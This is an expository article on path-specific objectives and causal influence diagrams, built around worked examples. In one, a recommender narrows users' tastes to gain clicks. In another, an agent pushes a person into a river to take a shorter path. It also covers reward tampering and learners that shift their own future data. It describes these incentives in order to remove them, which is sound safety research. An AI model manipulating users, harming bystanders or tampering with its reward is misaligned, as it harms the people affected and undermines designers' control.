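# Path-specific objectives and other ways of cutting causal paths in an agent's objective

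## How causal diagrams show what an agent has reason to influence

A path-specific objective is a training objective that gives an artificial agent credit for only some of the consequences of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such agents, the agent receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour maximises it. That behaviour may include influencing things the designers would like the agent to leave alone, such as users' preferences, the inputs the agent will receive later, or the process that computes the reward. A path-specific objective scores each action only by its effects along permitted causal paths. Other proposals leave the reward as it is and change how the agent chooses, so that it treats the decisions of other agents, or of its own later self, as beyond its influence.

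Both remedies need a model of what causes what, usually a causal influence diagram, which is a directed graph of a decision problem with arrows for causal influence and for information. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that researchers have used such models to study agents that modify their own reward function, recommenders that polarise their users' politics, and what it means for an AI system to be honest or manipulative.

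### The recommender as a diagram

Suppose a system chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for every click. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduces its theory with a case like this. The system can get clicks by learning what the user likes. It can also get them by making the user more predictable, since someone whose interests have narrowed to a few inflammatory subjects may click more predictably than someone who reads widely. The designers want the system to get clicks by predicting the user's interests well, and would rather it didn't change those interests to do so.

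The diagram has five nodes. The user's original tastes have arrows to the system's profile of the user and to the user's later tastes. The profile has an arrow to the posts. The posts have arrows to the later tastes and the clicks, and the later tastes also have an arrow to the clicks. Original and later tastes need separate nodes because the graph cannot contain loops.

"Posts" is the action node (many papers call it the decision node), where the agent chooses. "Clicks" is the utility node, the quantity the agent maximises, and no arrow leaves it. The other three are structure nodes, which describe the environment. An arrow into the action node is an information link, which represents something the agent knows when it chooses. Here the system sees only its profile of the user. All other arrows represent causal influence.

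The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not by how much. To specify that, each node except the action node needs a structural function, which computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term representing everything outside the diagram. The action node gets its function when the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing posts given the profile.

Some invented numbers will make this concrete. Let D be the choice of posts, with D = 0 for a mixed feed and D = 1 for a narrow, inflammatory one. Let O be how predictable the user's tastes were to begin with, on a scale from 0 to 1, and T how predictable they are later. Let U be clicks per hundred posts. Leave out the random terms, put O at 0.2, and suppose that

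T = O + 0.5 D

U = 10 + 40 T − 5 D

The last term means that the narrow feed by itself suits the user slightly worse and loses five clicks. Its advantage comes from making the user's tastes predictable, which brings in many clicks.

An intervention, written do(D = 1), sets a variable to a fixed value by replacing its function with a constant, and leaves every other function unchanged. Later tastes are 0.7 and clicks are 33 under do(D = 1), compared with 0.2 and 18 under do(D = 0). T(1) and T(0) denote the values of T under do(D = 1) and do(D = 0).

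Most of the theory relies on one more construction, the nested counterfactual, in which one supposed value is itself the result of another supposition. For example, the user might see the narrow feed but have the tastes that the mixed feed would have produced, so D is 1 and T is T(0). Clicks are then 10 + 8 − 5 = 13. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining, and nested counterfactuals belong to the third. No one can run this trial, because a given user at a given time has received only one of the two feeds, but the structural functions still give a definite answer.

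### When influence over a variable pays

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its action affects that variable and it could gain utility through the effect. The formal version from Everitt and colleagues uses the nested counterfactual. Take an optimal policy, keep the agent's actual decision in force everywhere except in its influence on some variable X, and give X the value it would have had under another decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

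E[U with X set to X(d), given what the agent observes] ≠ E[U, given what the agent observes]

where E stands for the expected value. An earlier version of the definition, which Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, gave, spells out that the inequality has to hold for some observation that can actually occur and some alternative decision d.

In the example, the narrow feed is optimal because it gets 33 clicks, compared with 18 for the alternative. Keeping the narrow feed but returning the user's tastes to T(0) lowers clicks to 13. Because clicks change, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over its user's tastes.

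The agent has no instrumental control incentive over the user's original tastes, because no choice of posts changes what the user liked beforehand. Controlling those tastes would still be useful to it, since raising O from 0.2 to 0.4 would bring the narrow feed's clicks to 41. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used a broader notion, the intervention incentive, which covers any variable the agent would benefit from setting. Carey and colleagues objected that, on this definition, a chess program always has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring that about. The instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

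For a problem with a single decision, the graph alone determines where such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the action node through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the action to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so setting it to X(d) changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. Conversely, for any diagram with a complete path, some choice of structural functions produces the incentive. In the recommender's diagram, the later tastes and the clicks lie on such a path, but the profile and the original tastes do not.

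In the theorem, a graph "admits" an incentive if some set of functions compatible with the graph yields it, but the true functions may not. In the example, changing the 40 to 0 removes the incentive without changing the diagram. If the diagram is correct, a missing path therefore rules out the incentive, while a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. For problems with several decisions, the analyst must first assume a policy for the later decisions, which turns them into ordinary structure nodes.

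The recommender's reward is a counter that goes up by one at each click. It has no term for users' tastes, but the system still has an incentive to influence them because tastes cause clicks. The path from tastes to reward can also be longer. If the system earned reward for the number of users who come back next week, tastes would affect who comes back, and the directed path would run through one more node. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make this point in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, arguing that keeping a variable out of the reward function is not enough to protect it. Adding a term for tastes is also difficult, because someone would have to decide which preferences users ought to have, and the system would then have an incentive to instil them.

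Whether the criterion finds an incentive can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, discuss actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the two are drawn as separate agents, neither has an instrumental control incentive over the state of the world that results from the action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, which depends directly on the action and not on the resulting state. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its prediction, and its choice does not affect the state. If the pair is drawn as one agent that maximises reward, a path runs from action through state to reward, so the agent does have the incentive. Jørgensen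 and colleagues argue that the single-agent drawing is a legitimate summary of the two-agent one. An analyst who examined only the separate components would therefore miss an incentive that the system has as a whole.

This analysis concerns optimal policies. Whether a particular trained system acts on an incentive has to be tested, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this for language-model agents. The incentive comes from the working environment (deadlines, documentation, blocked official routes), not from the instructions. Two variants permit the same shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one. If an agent takes the shortcut more often in that variant, its usefulness is affecting the agent's behaviour, since permission is the same in both.

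### Whole effects and path-specific effects

The narrow feed gains fifteen clicks overall. Removing the recommender's reason to influence its users requires separating the clicks it gains by suiting the user from those it gains by changing the user. Statisticians and philosophers faced the same problem well before anyone applied it to agents. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* starts with a stock example, a birth-control pill that raises the risk of thrombosis through a blood chemical and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The net effect might be zero even though both paths are active.

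Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the definitions that later work on agents took over. Part of the idea is older: Robins and Greenland had defined what they called the pure direct effect in 1992, and Pearl renamed it the natural direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Every effect in this scheme compares an action with a reference, here the mixed feed. In work on agents the reference is the default action. The four combinations of feed and tastes give these clicks per hundred posts:

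| | Tastes as the mixed feed leaves them (T = 0.2) | Tastes as the narrow feed leaves them (T = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed feed (D = 0) | 18 | 38 |
| Narrow feed (D = 1) | 13 | 33 |

The total effect of switching to the narrow feed is the bottom right cell minus the top left one, or 33 − 18 = 15. The natural direct effect is 13 − 18 = −5, which comes from changing the feed while holding tastes where the default would have left them. The natural indirect effect is 38 − 18 = 20, which comes from keeping the mixed feed but giving the user the tastes that the narrow feed would have produced. An agent that maximises the total effect picks the narrow feed, while one that maximises the direct effect picks the mixed feed, because the narrow feed is worse without the change in tastes.

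The direct effect of −5 and the indirect effect of 20 add up to the total effect of 15 because the equations are linear. If the narrow feed worked especially well on users with predictable tastes, the equation for clicks could include an extra term, 20 D T. The narrow feed would then get 17 clicks with tastes at 0.2 and 47 with tastes at 0.7. The total effect would be 29, the direct effect −1 and the indirect effect still 20, which leaves ten clicks that belong to neither path alone. The direct effect would also depend on the value at which tastes are held, since the mixed feed gets one more click than the narrow feed at 0.2 but nine fewer at 0.7.

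Pearl distinguishes two ways of holding a variable fixed. In a controlled effect, the analyst sets it to the same value for everyone. In a natural effect, each individual keeps the value they would have had under the reference action. He illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin alters how well the drug works. Stopping the drug from causing headaches would cut only the path from drug to headache. People would still get headaches from other causes and take aspirin for them.

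The general definition of a path-specific effect is based on this switching. It starts with a choice of which arrows may carry the effect. Each structural function then uses the new value of any input that arrives along a chosen arrow, and for every other input it uses the value that input would have had under the reference action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

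On a larger graph, this can require a variable to have two values at once. Suppose posts affect tastes and visits, tastes affect visits and clicks, and visits affect clicks. To isolate the path from posts through tastes and visits to clicks, the function for visits must take the new tastes and the old posts, while the function for clicks takes the new visits and the old tastes. No experiment on real users can give tastes both values at once, and Pearl notes that data cannot in general determine this effect even when the diagram has no hidden common causes. The difficulty arises whenever a variable affected by the action influences the outcome along both a permitted path and a forbidden one. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) sets out this condition, which statisticians call the recanting witness criterion because the variable transmits the change along one path but not the other, like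 a witness who retracts testimony. Computing such effects requires a simulator or assumptions that experiments cannot check.

### What a cut removes

A path-specific objective trains the agent on a path-specific effect instead of the total effect. The designers remove an arrow on the unwanted path from the model they use to evaluate actions. They then give the variable at the arrow's head an imputed value, usually the one it would have had under the default action. In the recommender, the arrow runs from posts to later tastes, and the imputed value is 0.2. By the path criterion, the agent has no incentive to influence tastes in the altered graph, because tastes there do not depend on posts, so setting them to T(d) changes nothing.

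The arrow cut from the objective still exists in the real world. If the example is changed so that the narrow feed suits the user's present tastes slightly better than the mixed one, with +5 in the equation where it had −5, then with tastes imputed at 0.2 the narrow feed scores 23 and the mixed feed 18. The recommender chooses the narrow feed for an unobjectionable reason, but the user's tastes still shift from 0.2 to 0.7, as before. That shift is a side effect, a change the agent causes without using it as a means to utility. Farquhar and colleagues say that a policy trained this way may still affect the protected variable systematically. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrast path-specific objectives with impact penalties. A penalty makes the agent try to avoid change, whereas a path-specific objective only stops it trying to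 bring change about.

The imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the path would be open again. It does not have to be accurate to remove the incentive. In the version of the example with the extra 20 D T term, imputing tastes at 0.7 removes the incentive as completely as imputing them at 0.2, but it also makes the recommender choose the narrow feed. A cut can therefore satisfy the path criterion and still lead the agent to take the action the designers were worried about, if the default is poorly chosen.

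### Training objective or decision rule

A designer can cut a causal path in either of two places. With a path-specific objective, the cut is made in the training process. The designers use their own causal model to impute values and give the agent the resulting scores, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to those scores. The agent itself may contain no causal model.

The cut can also be part of the rule a finished agent uses to choose its actions. Farquhar and colleagues describe a 2016 proposal by Taylor in which the agent works out how some part of the world would be distributed under a natural decision, holds that distribution fixed, and takes the action that does best under that assumption. Another such rule is lonely causal decision theory, which cuts the last arrow of every path from the agent's decision to anyone else's decision. Such rules require the agent to have an explicit model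 of its situation that includes the relevant variables, and the cut lasts as long as the agent follows the rule.

What an agent learns to pursue can differ from the objective it was trained on. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues covers goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on the right reward learns to pursue something else that happened to go with it. In their example, a game-playing agent rewarded in training for reaching a coin fails once the coin's position changes. They attribute the failure to the training data, in which a causal arrow existed but produced no statistical pattern the agent could learn from.

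A path-specific objective has the same problem. If the posts available in training hardly change anyone's tastes, imputed and actual tastes are nearly equal, and the score with the cut is nearly the same as the score without it. Training could then produce either an agent that disregards its effect on tastes or one that would exploit that effect given the chance, and engineers could not tell from the scores which they had. The proof that the incentive is gone applies to an agent that is optimal for the altered model, but it does not show that training has produced such an agent. Engineers avoid this problem if they write a decision rule into the agent directly, but not if they train the agent in the hope that it will learn to follow the rule.

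Cuts of either kind vary in which arrow the designer removes, what value replaces it, which incentive disappears, and what useful behaviour is lost as a result. For the recommender with the original numbers, the designer cuts the arrow from posts to later tastes and uses an imputed value of 0.2, the value a mixed feed would leave. This removes the incentive to make users predictable, but it also reduces clicks per hundred posts from a possible 33 to 18. The recommender also loses the ability to broaden a user's tastes on purpose, even for a user who would have welcomed it.

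## A person blocking the short path: the general method

The recommender made a single choice, but most agents make many in a row, and an early action may be useful only because of what it makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues explain their method with a small example of this kind, in which an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long path is always open, but the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives and is worth little. A person standing beside a river is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them in.

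| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Push | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The reward function contains no term for the person's welfare. An agent that maximises total reward therefore pushes the person, which earns 0, and takes the short way on the next step, which earns 10, because the long way would earn only 1. A directed path runs from the push through the person's position to the reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over where the person is.

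For the path-specific agent, the designers calculate the reward of every plan as if the person stayed on the short path, whatever the agent does. The short path therefore counts as blocked even after a push. Pushing the person and taking the short path scores 0 and taking the long path scores 1, so the agent takes the long path.

The designers could also have penalized the agent for pushing. With a penalty of 11, pushing and then taking the short path would score −1, so even an ordinary agent would go round. Farquhar and colleagues grant that this would work here, but they intend their method for cases in which nobody knows how to write the penalty.

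### Delicate state and robust state

The method first splits the environment's state into two parts. The delicate part is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The robust part is everything else, and the agent may use it freely. In the example, the person's position is delicate and the agent's position is robust.

Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a part of the state can be hard to reward. First, there may be no defensible ranking of its values, as with a user's political views, or it may be wrong to write one down. Second, a ranking may exist that the designers can't describe well. Third, the reward may be clear but unenforceable. For example, an agent that alters the machinery that computes its reward may also disable the punishment for altering it. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward, since rewarding a trading agent for moving a market price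 could amount to market manipulation. Fifth, the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge has to apply the law without regard to the political consequences. In the last three cases, the designers may know exactly which outcome they would like and still have good reason not to reward the agent for it.

"Deliberate action" needs a meaning that applies to a machine. Farquhar and colleagues, following a 2018 proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, say that an agent influences a variable intentionally if it has an incentive to influence that variable and does so. An analyst can check this on a causal diagram without knowing how the agent works internally.

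Designers have to decide which parts of the state to treat as delicate, and this is a moral judgement that they can't derive from a theorem. They also have to choose the variables, which is easy for a path and a river but much harder for a person's opinions. The method assumes that the delicate state is stable, meaning that an agent's unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful.

### The objective and the proof

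The general setting is a Markov decision process, a problem that unfolds in steps, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Each step t has a robust state S_t, a delicate state Z_t, an action A_t and a reward R_t. Both states and the action have arrows to the next robust state and the next delicate state.

To score an action at step t, the designers choose three things. They choose which arrows may carry the effect, and these form a subgraph G′ of the full graph. They choose a policy π for the agent's later actions, normally the one the agent currently expects to follow. And they choose a default action ā. With the later actions settled, only one decision is left, so the path criterion for single decisions applies. The path-specific objective for a candidate action a is then

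SE(a, ā; U) along G′, with later actions following π

where U is the total reward and SE is the path-specific effect on it of taking a instead of ā.

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns the subgraph that protects the delicate state. From step t onwards, this subgraph leaves out every arrow from an action to the next delicate state and every arrow from a robust state to the next delicate state. According to the proposition, the agent then has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state at any later step, and the objective equals, up to a constant,

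U under action a and policy π, with Z held at Z(ā)

This is the total reward if the agent takes action a while the delicate state evolves as it would have under the default action.

By the path criterion, the agent has no incentive to influence the delicate state, because no directed path leads from its action to that state, so none leads through it to the reward. Once the arrows from actions and from the robust state are both cut, the only arrow into each later delicate state comes from the delicate state one step before, and that chain starts with the state the agent finds when it makes its decision. Cutting only the arrows from actions would not be enough, because the agent could move somewhere and affect the person through its new position.

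The formula follows from the definition of a path-specific effect as the total effect in a modified model. No permitted path leads from the action to the delicate state, so in that model the state always has the value Z(ā), and every function that uses the state, including the reward, receives Z(ā). Everything else responds to the action as usual. The total effect is the reward under a minus the reward under ā. The reward under ā is the same for every candidate action, so subtracting it cannot change which action scores highest.

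An agent that maximises this objective behaves exactly like an agent that maximises ordinary reward in the modified model. Its incentives are therefore those of the modified graph, where it has no incentive to control the delicate state, although it would have one in the true graph.

The result also holds for agents that see only part of the state. The designers must then cut the paths through both the hidden and the visible delicate state. They must also know the hidden part, because the agent cannot compute its score from what it sees.

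### Three ways to choose the imputed value

The proposition holds for any default action, but the choice affects what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of filling in the delicate state, and a slightly richer version of the example shows how they differ. Suppose a person left alone walks off the path before the next step one time in five, a person who hears a polite request does so half the time, and the ice cream will survive exactly one step of waiting. The agent can wait, then take the short way if it is clear and the long way if not.

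| Method | Where the person is at later steps | What the designers need | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | where they would be if a trusted policy were acting (here, one that asks politely) | a simulation of the whole system | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |
| State baseline | where a rule about people's usual movements puts them | knowledge of how the state tends to change | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 |
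| Fixed state | where they are now | a record of the state | 1 |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as fallbacks. A fixed state makes sense when the designers expect little change. If they imputed the delicate state from the agent's own policy and the real dynamics, they would recover ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent would still have an incentive to influence that state.

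None of the three methods gives the agent a reason to ask the person to move. A request works by changing the person's position, and the designers have cut that path for both requests and shoves. The policy baseline even scores the agent as if it had asked, so it can stay silent and score 5.5, although the path will then be clear only one time in five. This makes the agent less capable, because the methods treat every way of changing the person's position as off limits when the designers object to only one.

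The agent has no reason to refrain from pushing either. Pushing and waiting each take one step, and the imputed position ignores the push, so they score the same under all three methods. Whatever breaks ties decides between them, and if the agent happens to push, the short way really is open on the next step. The original payoffs have the same gap, since pushing and then going the long way scores 1, the same as going the long way at once, unless a lost step lowers the score. The objective therefore relies heavily on stability, and the position of a person beside a river is not very stable.

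In all three methods, the imputed value must not depend on the agent's action. If the designers took the person's position from a camera one step after the agent moved, the camera would show an empty path after a push, the short way would score 10, and the agent would again have an incentive to push. Indirect dependence is easier to miss. If the designers estimated the person's position from the agent's new one, reasoning that two bodies cannot occupy the same spot, the agent could raise its score by standing where the person had stood.

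Farquhar and colleagues also require that, during training, the imputed value not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the standard proofs that a reinforcement-learning algorithm settles on a good policy assume the target stays fixed as the policy changes.

### When the person falls in by accident

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a fallible version of the agent, which takes a random action with probability 0.1 at each step. It occasionally pushes the person into the river by mistake and then takes the short path.

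Taking the short way after an accidental push is consistent with the cut, because the designers fix the person's position as it is at the moment of each decision. While the agent is choosing whether to push, the person is on the path, so the designers impute "on the path" to every later step. After an accidental push, the person is already in the river at the next decision, and no action now open to the agent caused that. The imputed position is therefore "in the river", and the short way scores 10. If the designers had used the starting position throughout, the agent would have taken the long way even though the path was empty.

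For this to work, the imputation has to cover all the steps that follow each decision. If the designers scored every step using the person's actual position at that step and added up the results, a push on the first step would raise the score on the second, which would reopen the path.

The paper gives these expected returns:

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Path-specific score | Reward with a penalty of 11 for pushing |
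|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The figure of 1.43 is hard to reproduce exactly. A direct calculation from the payoffs gives about 1.30 if the random action is any of the three, and about 1.45 if it is always one of the two that the agent would not have chosen. With the penalty, the same calculations give 0.92 and 0.87, which both round to the paper's 0.9. An agent that slipped at random in the same way but otherwise always went the long way would get only about 0.63 or 0.45, so adapting to the accident recovers part of the loss.

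Farquhar and colleagues think an agent should behave this way in many cases. It responds to changes in the world, including ones it caused by mistake, but has no reason to bring them about. A drawback is that an agent with a rope would also have no reason to pull the person out, because a rescue would influence the person's position too.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

To compute the score, the designers need to know what the delicate state would have been under the default action while everything else responds to the actual action. They can learn this from experiments if the effects reach only one step ahead, but generally not if they reach further.

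*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments are enough to determine a path-specific effect. Its example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

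Now suppose someone asks how AZT would affect survival if doctors gave antibiotics exactly as they would have without AZT. The answer has to combine the direct effect on survival of whatever pneumonia patients have when they take AZT with the antibiotics doctors would have prescribed for the pneumonia those patients would have had without it. Pneumonia is called a recanting witness because the question requires both of these values. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival along only one path.

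The proof uses two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but give different values for the path-specific effect. Translated into the AZT example, the models involve three equally common types of patient. The translation also requires an invented rule that patients die if and only if they have pneumonia and get no antibiotics.

| Type of patient | Model 1: without AZT / with AZT | Model 2: without AZT / with AZT |
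|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia / healthy | healthy / healthy |
| B | healthy / pneumonia | healthy / pneumonia |
| C | healthy / pneumonia | pneumonia / pneumonia |

In both models, one patient in three gets pneumonia without AZT and two in three get it with AZT. No trial can distinguish the models, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. Suppose everyone takes AZT, but only patients who would have had pneumonia without it get antibiotics. In Model 1, types B and C fall ill and get no antibiotics, so two thirds of the patients die. In Model 2, type C would have had pneumonia anyway and gets antibiotics, so only one third die.

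Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot, in general, determine a path-specific effect when a recanting witness exists. When none exists, experiments can determine the effect, provided that the random terms of different variables are independent. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the result in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues reverse it when they cite it, writing that the effect cannot be identified if and only if there is no recanting witness. This is evidently a slip, since they then use a recanting witness in their own diagram to illustrate why the effect cannot be identified.

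That node is the robust state one step after the action. In the ice-cream example, the agent's new position affects its reward, which the designers permit. It also affects where the person goes next, and through that later rewards, but the designers have cut this path. So the reward has to depend on the agent's new position, while the person's movement has to depend on the position the agent would have had under the default. This difficulty doesn't arise if the problem ends after one step, because the agent's new position has no time to affect the person.

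### Cutting only at the action

Avin and colleagues also show that every path-specific effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. A designer who wanted a score that experiments could check might therefore cut the arrow from the agent's action to the person's position and keep the one from the agent's position. But the agent could still influence the person through its own position, for instance by standing so close that they step back.

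Medical researchers had already optimised policies under a cut of this limited kind. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) defined treatment policies that act only along certain causal pathways, and gave a general algorithm for identifying their outcomes from data. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser applied the idea to HIV in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018). Some antiretroviral drugs work well chemically but are toxic, so patients skip doses, and a policy that maximises the overall outcome mixes the drug's chemical effect with the effect of skipped doses. They looked for the policy that would do best if toxicity and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug) responded as they would to a reference treatment.

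They had records of more than 50,000 patients in Nigeria and studied two treatment decisions in the first year. Farquhar and colleagues describe this work as limited to a single time-step, but the theory covers any number of decisions. Experiments or suitable records can identify the effect over several steps because the method cuts only arrows from treatments to toxicity and adherence. The drawback, as just described, is that a drug chosen at the first decision changes the patient's health after six months, and that health can still affect adherence in the following six.

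The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function, at the end of the year, and it averaged 5.64 in the data. One learning method gave an expected value of 7.34 for the path-specific policy and 6.89 for the ordinary one, with 95% intervals that overlap widely (6.10 to 7.55 and 5.82 to 7.12). In one of the two single-decision comparisons, the ordinary policy did better, at 5.79 against 5.62. Even if the 7.34 estimate is accurate, a clinic that adopted the path-specific policy should not expect that result, because it describes patients whose toxicity and adherence follow the reference treatment. The scores of a path-specific agent need the same caution because they measure how well it would do in the altered model.

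### What assumptions and simulation add

When there is a recanting witness, data alone can't determine the path-specific effect, so we have to add an assumption. In the AZT example, the missing quantity is the share of patients who would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it. The two known rates, one third and two thirds, imply only that this share is between one third and two thirds. If AZT never prevents pneumonia, the share is one third. If whether a patient would get pneumonia with AZT is independent of whether they would get it without AZT, the share is 2/3 × 2/3, or four ninths.

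Farquhar and colleagues mention independence assumptions of this sort and cite Robins and Richardson (2010), whose *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* compares four classes of causal model. The assumption has to be strong. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* that independence between the random terms of different variables is not sufficient. The missing information concerns a single variable under two different treatments, and both AZT models already have independent random terms.

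Le and colleagues study a substitute that can be identified from data. It replaces the witness on one path with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the values the witness takes across similar individuals. For AZT, this means giving each patient the prescription of a randomly chosen patient who did not take the drug, which again leads to death in four ninths of cases. If the outcome is linear and the effects of the witness and the later variable add up, the substitute equals the true path-specific effect. The AZT example does not meet this condition, because pneumonia and the lack of antibiotics kill only in combination.

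The substitute can mislead outside such simple cases. Le and colleagues chose four non-linear scenarios in which the same path could help some individuals and harm others, and simulated them with 320 numerical settings in all. The substitute had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths in the wrong order of importance in 15% to 56%. An objective built on it could therefore reward an action whose permitted effects are harmful.

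The same obstacle appears with several agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) analyses the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' behaviour, and finds that it is not identifiable when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. A counterfactual version of the effect becomes identifiable under noise monotonicity, which means roughly that a larger random term always pushes a variable in the same direction. Any decision problem of the kind the paper studies can be represented by some model with this property, so observations can neither contradict nor support the assumption.

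Sometimes the witness is unmeasured. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to use two measured proxies in its place. The method recovers a narrower effect, which runs from the treatment directly to a later variable and then to the outcome, with the witness kept at its untreated value. Even this requires assuming that certain variables in the treated and untreated worlds are independent. Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, so a designer who wants to protect them may face missing measurements as well as the identification problem.

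A simulator avoids the problem within the simulated world, because it contains the structural functions and the random draws. The designers can run it once with the default action and record the delicate state, then run it again with the same random draws and the candidate action, feeding in the recorded delicate state. The second run gives the exact score for the simulated world. But two simulators could match every experiment on the real world and still give different scores, as the two AZT models do. Picking the wrong simulator would not restore the incentive, because the recorded delicate state still does not depend on the candidate action. The agent might still choose the wrong action for reasons unrelated to the delicate state.

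## A learner that can change its own future inputs

Most machine-learning methods assume that a learner's outputs don't affect the data it will receive, but this is often false for a system in use. A news recommender that favours inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and the readers who stay may be easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. The term excludes shifts with other causes, such as the change from summer to snowy roads for a crash-prediction program trained on summer driving.

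The shift can change which inputs arrive, as when readers leave. It can also change the right answer for a given input, as when readers who keep seeing a story come to believe it and click on more like it. Neither change is always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions prevents some of the crashes it predicts, which is its purpose. A harmful shift also doesn't have to improve the score. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case in which asthmatic patients appeared to be at low risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less, the prediction would become false.

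The problem is a shift in the learner's inputs that raises its score in a way the designers did not intend. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the learner's output through its later inputs to its later score, so the learner can have an instrumental control incentive over those inputs. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish whether an incentive is present from whether it is hidden, which the diagram does not show. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For instance, any learner could score better by fitting the test data, but engineers usually keep those data away from it. A hidden incentive is still present, and a harmless-looking change to the training procedure can reveal it.

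### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built a small test to find out which training procedures reveal the incentive. At each step the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point, whatever happened before, and raises the next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner cannot see its previous move. In the basic version, its policy is a single number that determines the probability of defecting.

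A reward's weight is multiplied by the discount factor γ for each step of delay, so γ determines how much the next step should matter. Cooperating gives more total discounted reward than defecting if γ is above 1/2. The test sets γ to 0, which means the learner is supposed to be myopic and maximise only its present reward, so it passes by defecting and fails by cooperating. Learners that pass earn less reward over time, but cooperation here stands for giving up some present performance to get easier data later, which is the behaviour the designers want to exclude.

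Setting γ to 0 works like cutting the last link in the path. The action still changes the next state, and that state still changes the next reward, but the next reward no longer counts towards the utility. By the path criterion, the learner therefore has no incentive to influence the next state.

A second test does the same for supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict given answers. The program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so its most accurate prediction is 0 for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the first number's entire variance from the expected error on the next step.

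### Which learners failed

Krueger and colleagues first trained the policy with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when reward follows it. With γ at 0 and nothing else added, this learner almost always passed, as did the ordinary supervised learner.

The next experiment added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every T steps, it ranks them by their latest reward, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and γ did not change. Learners now often failed both tests, mainly in large populations (the sizes were 10, 100 and 1,000) and when T was small. The paper plots the failure rates over training but doesn't give a single summary number.

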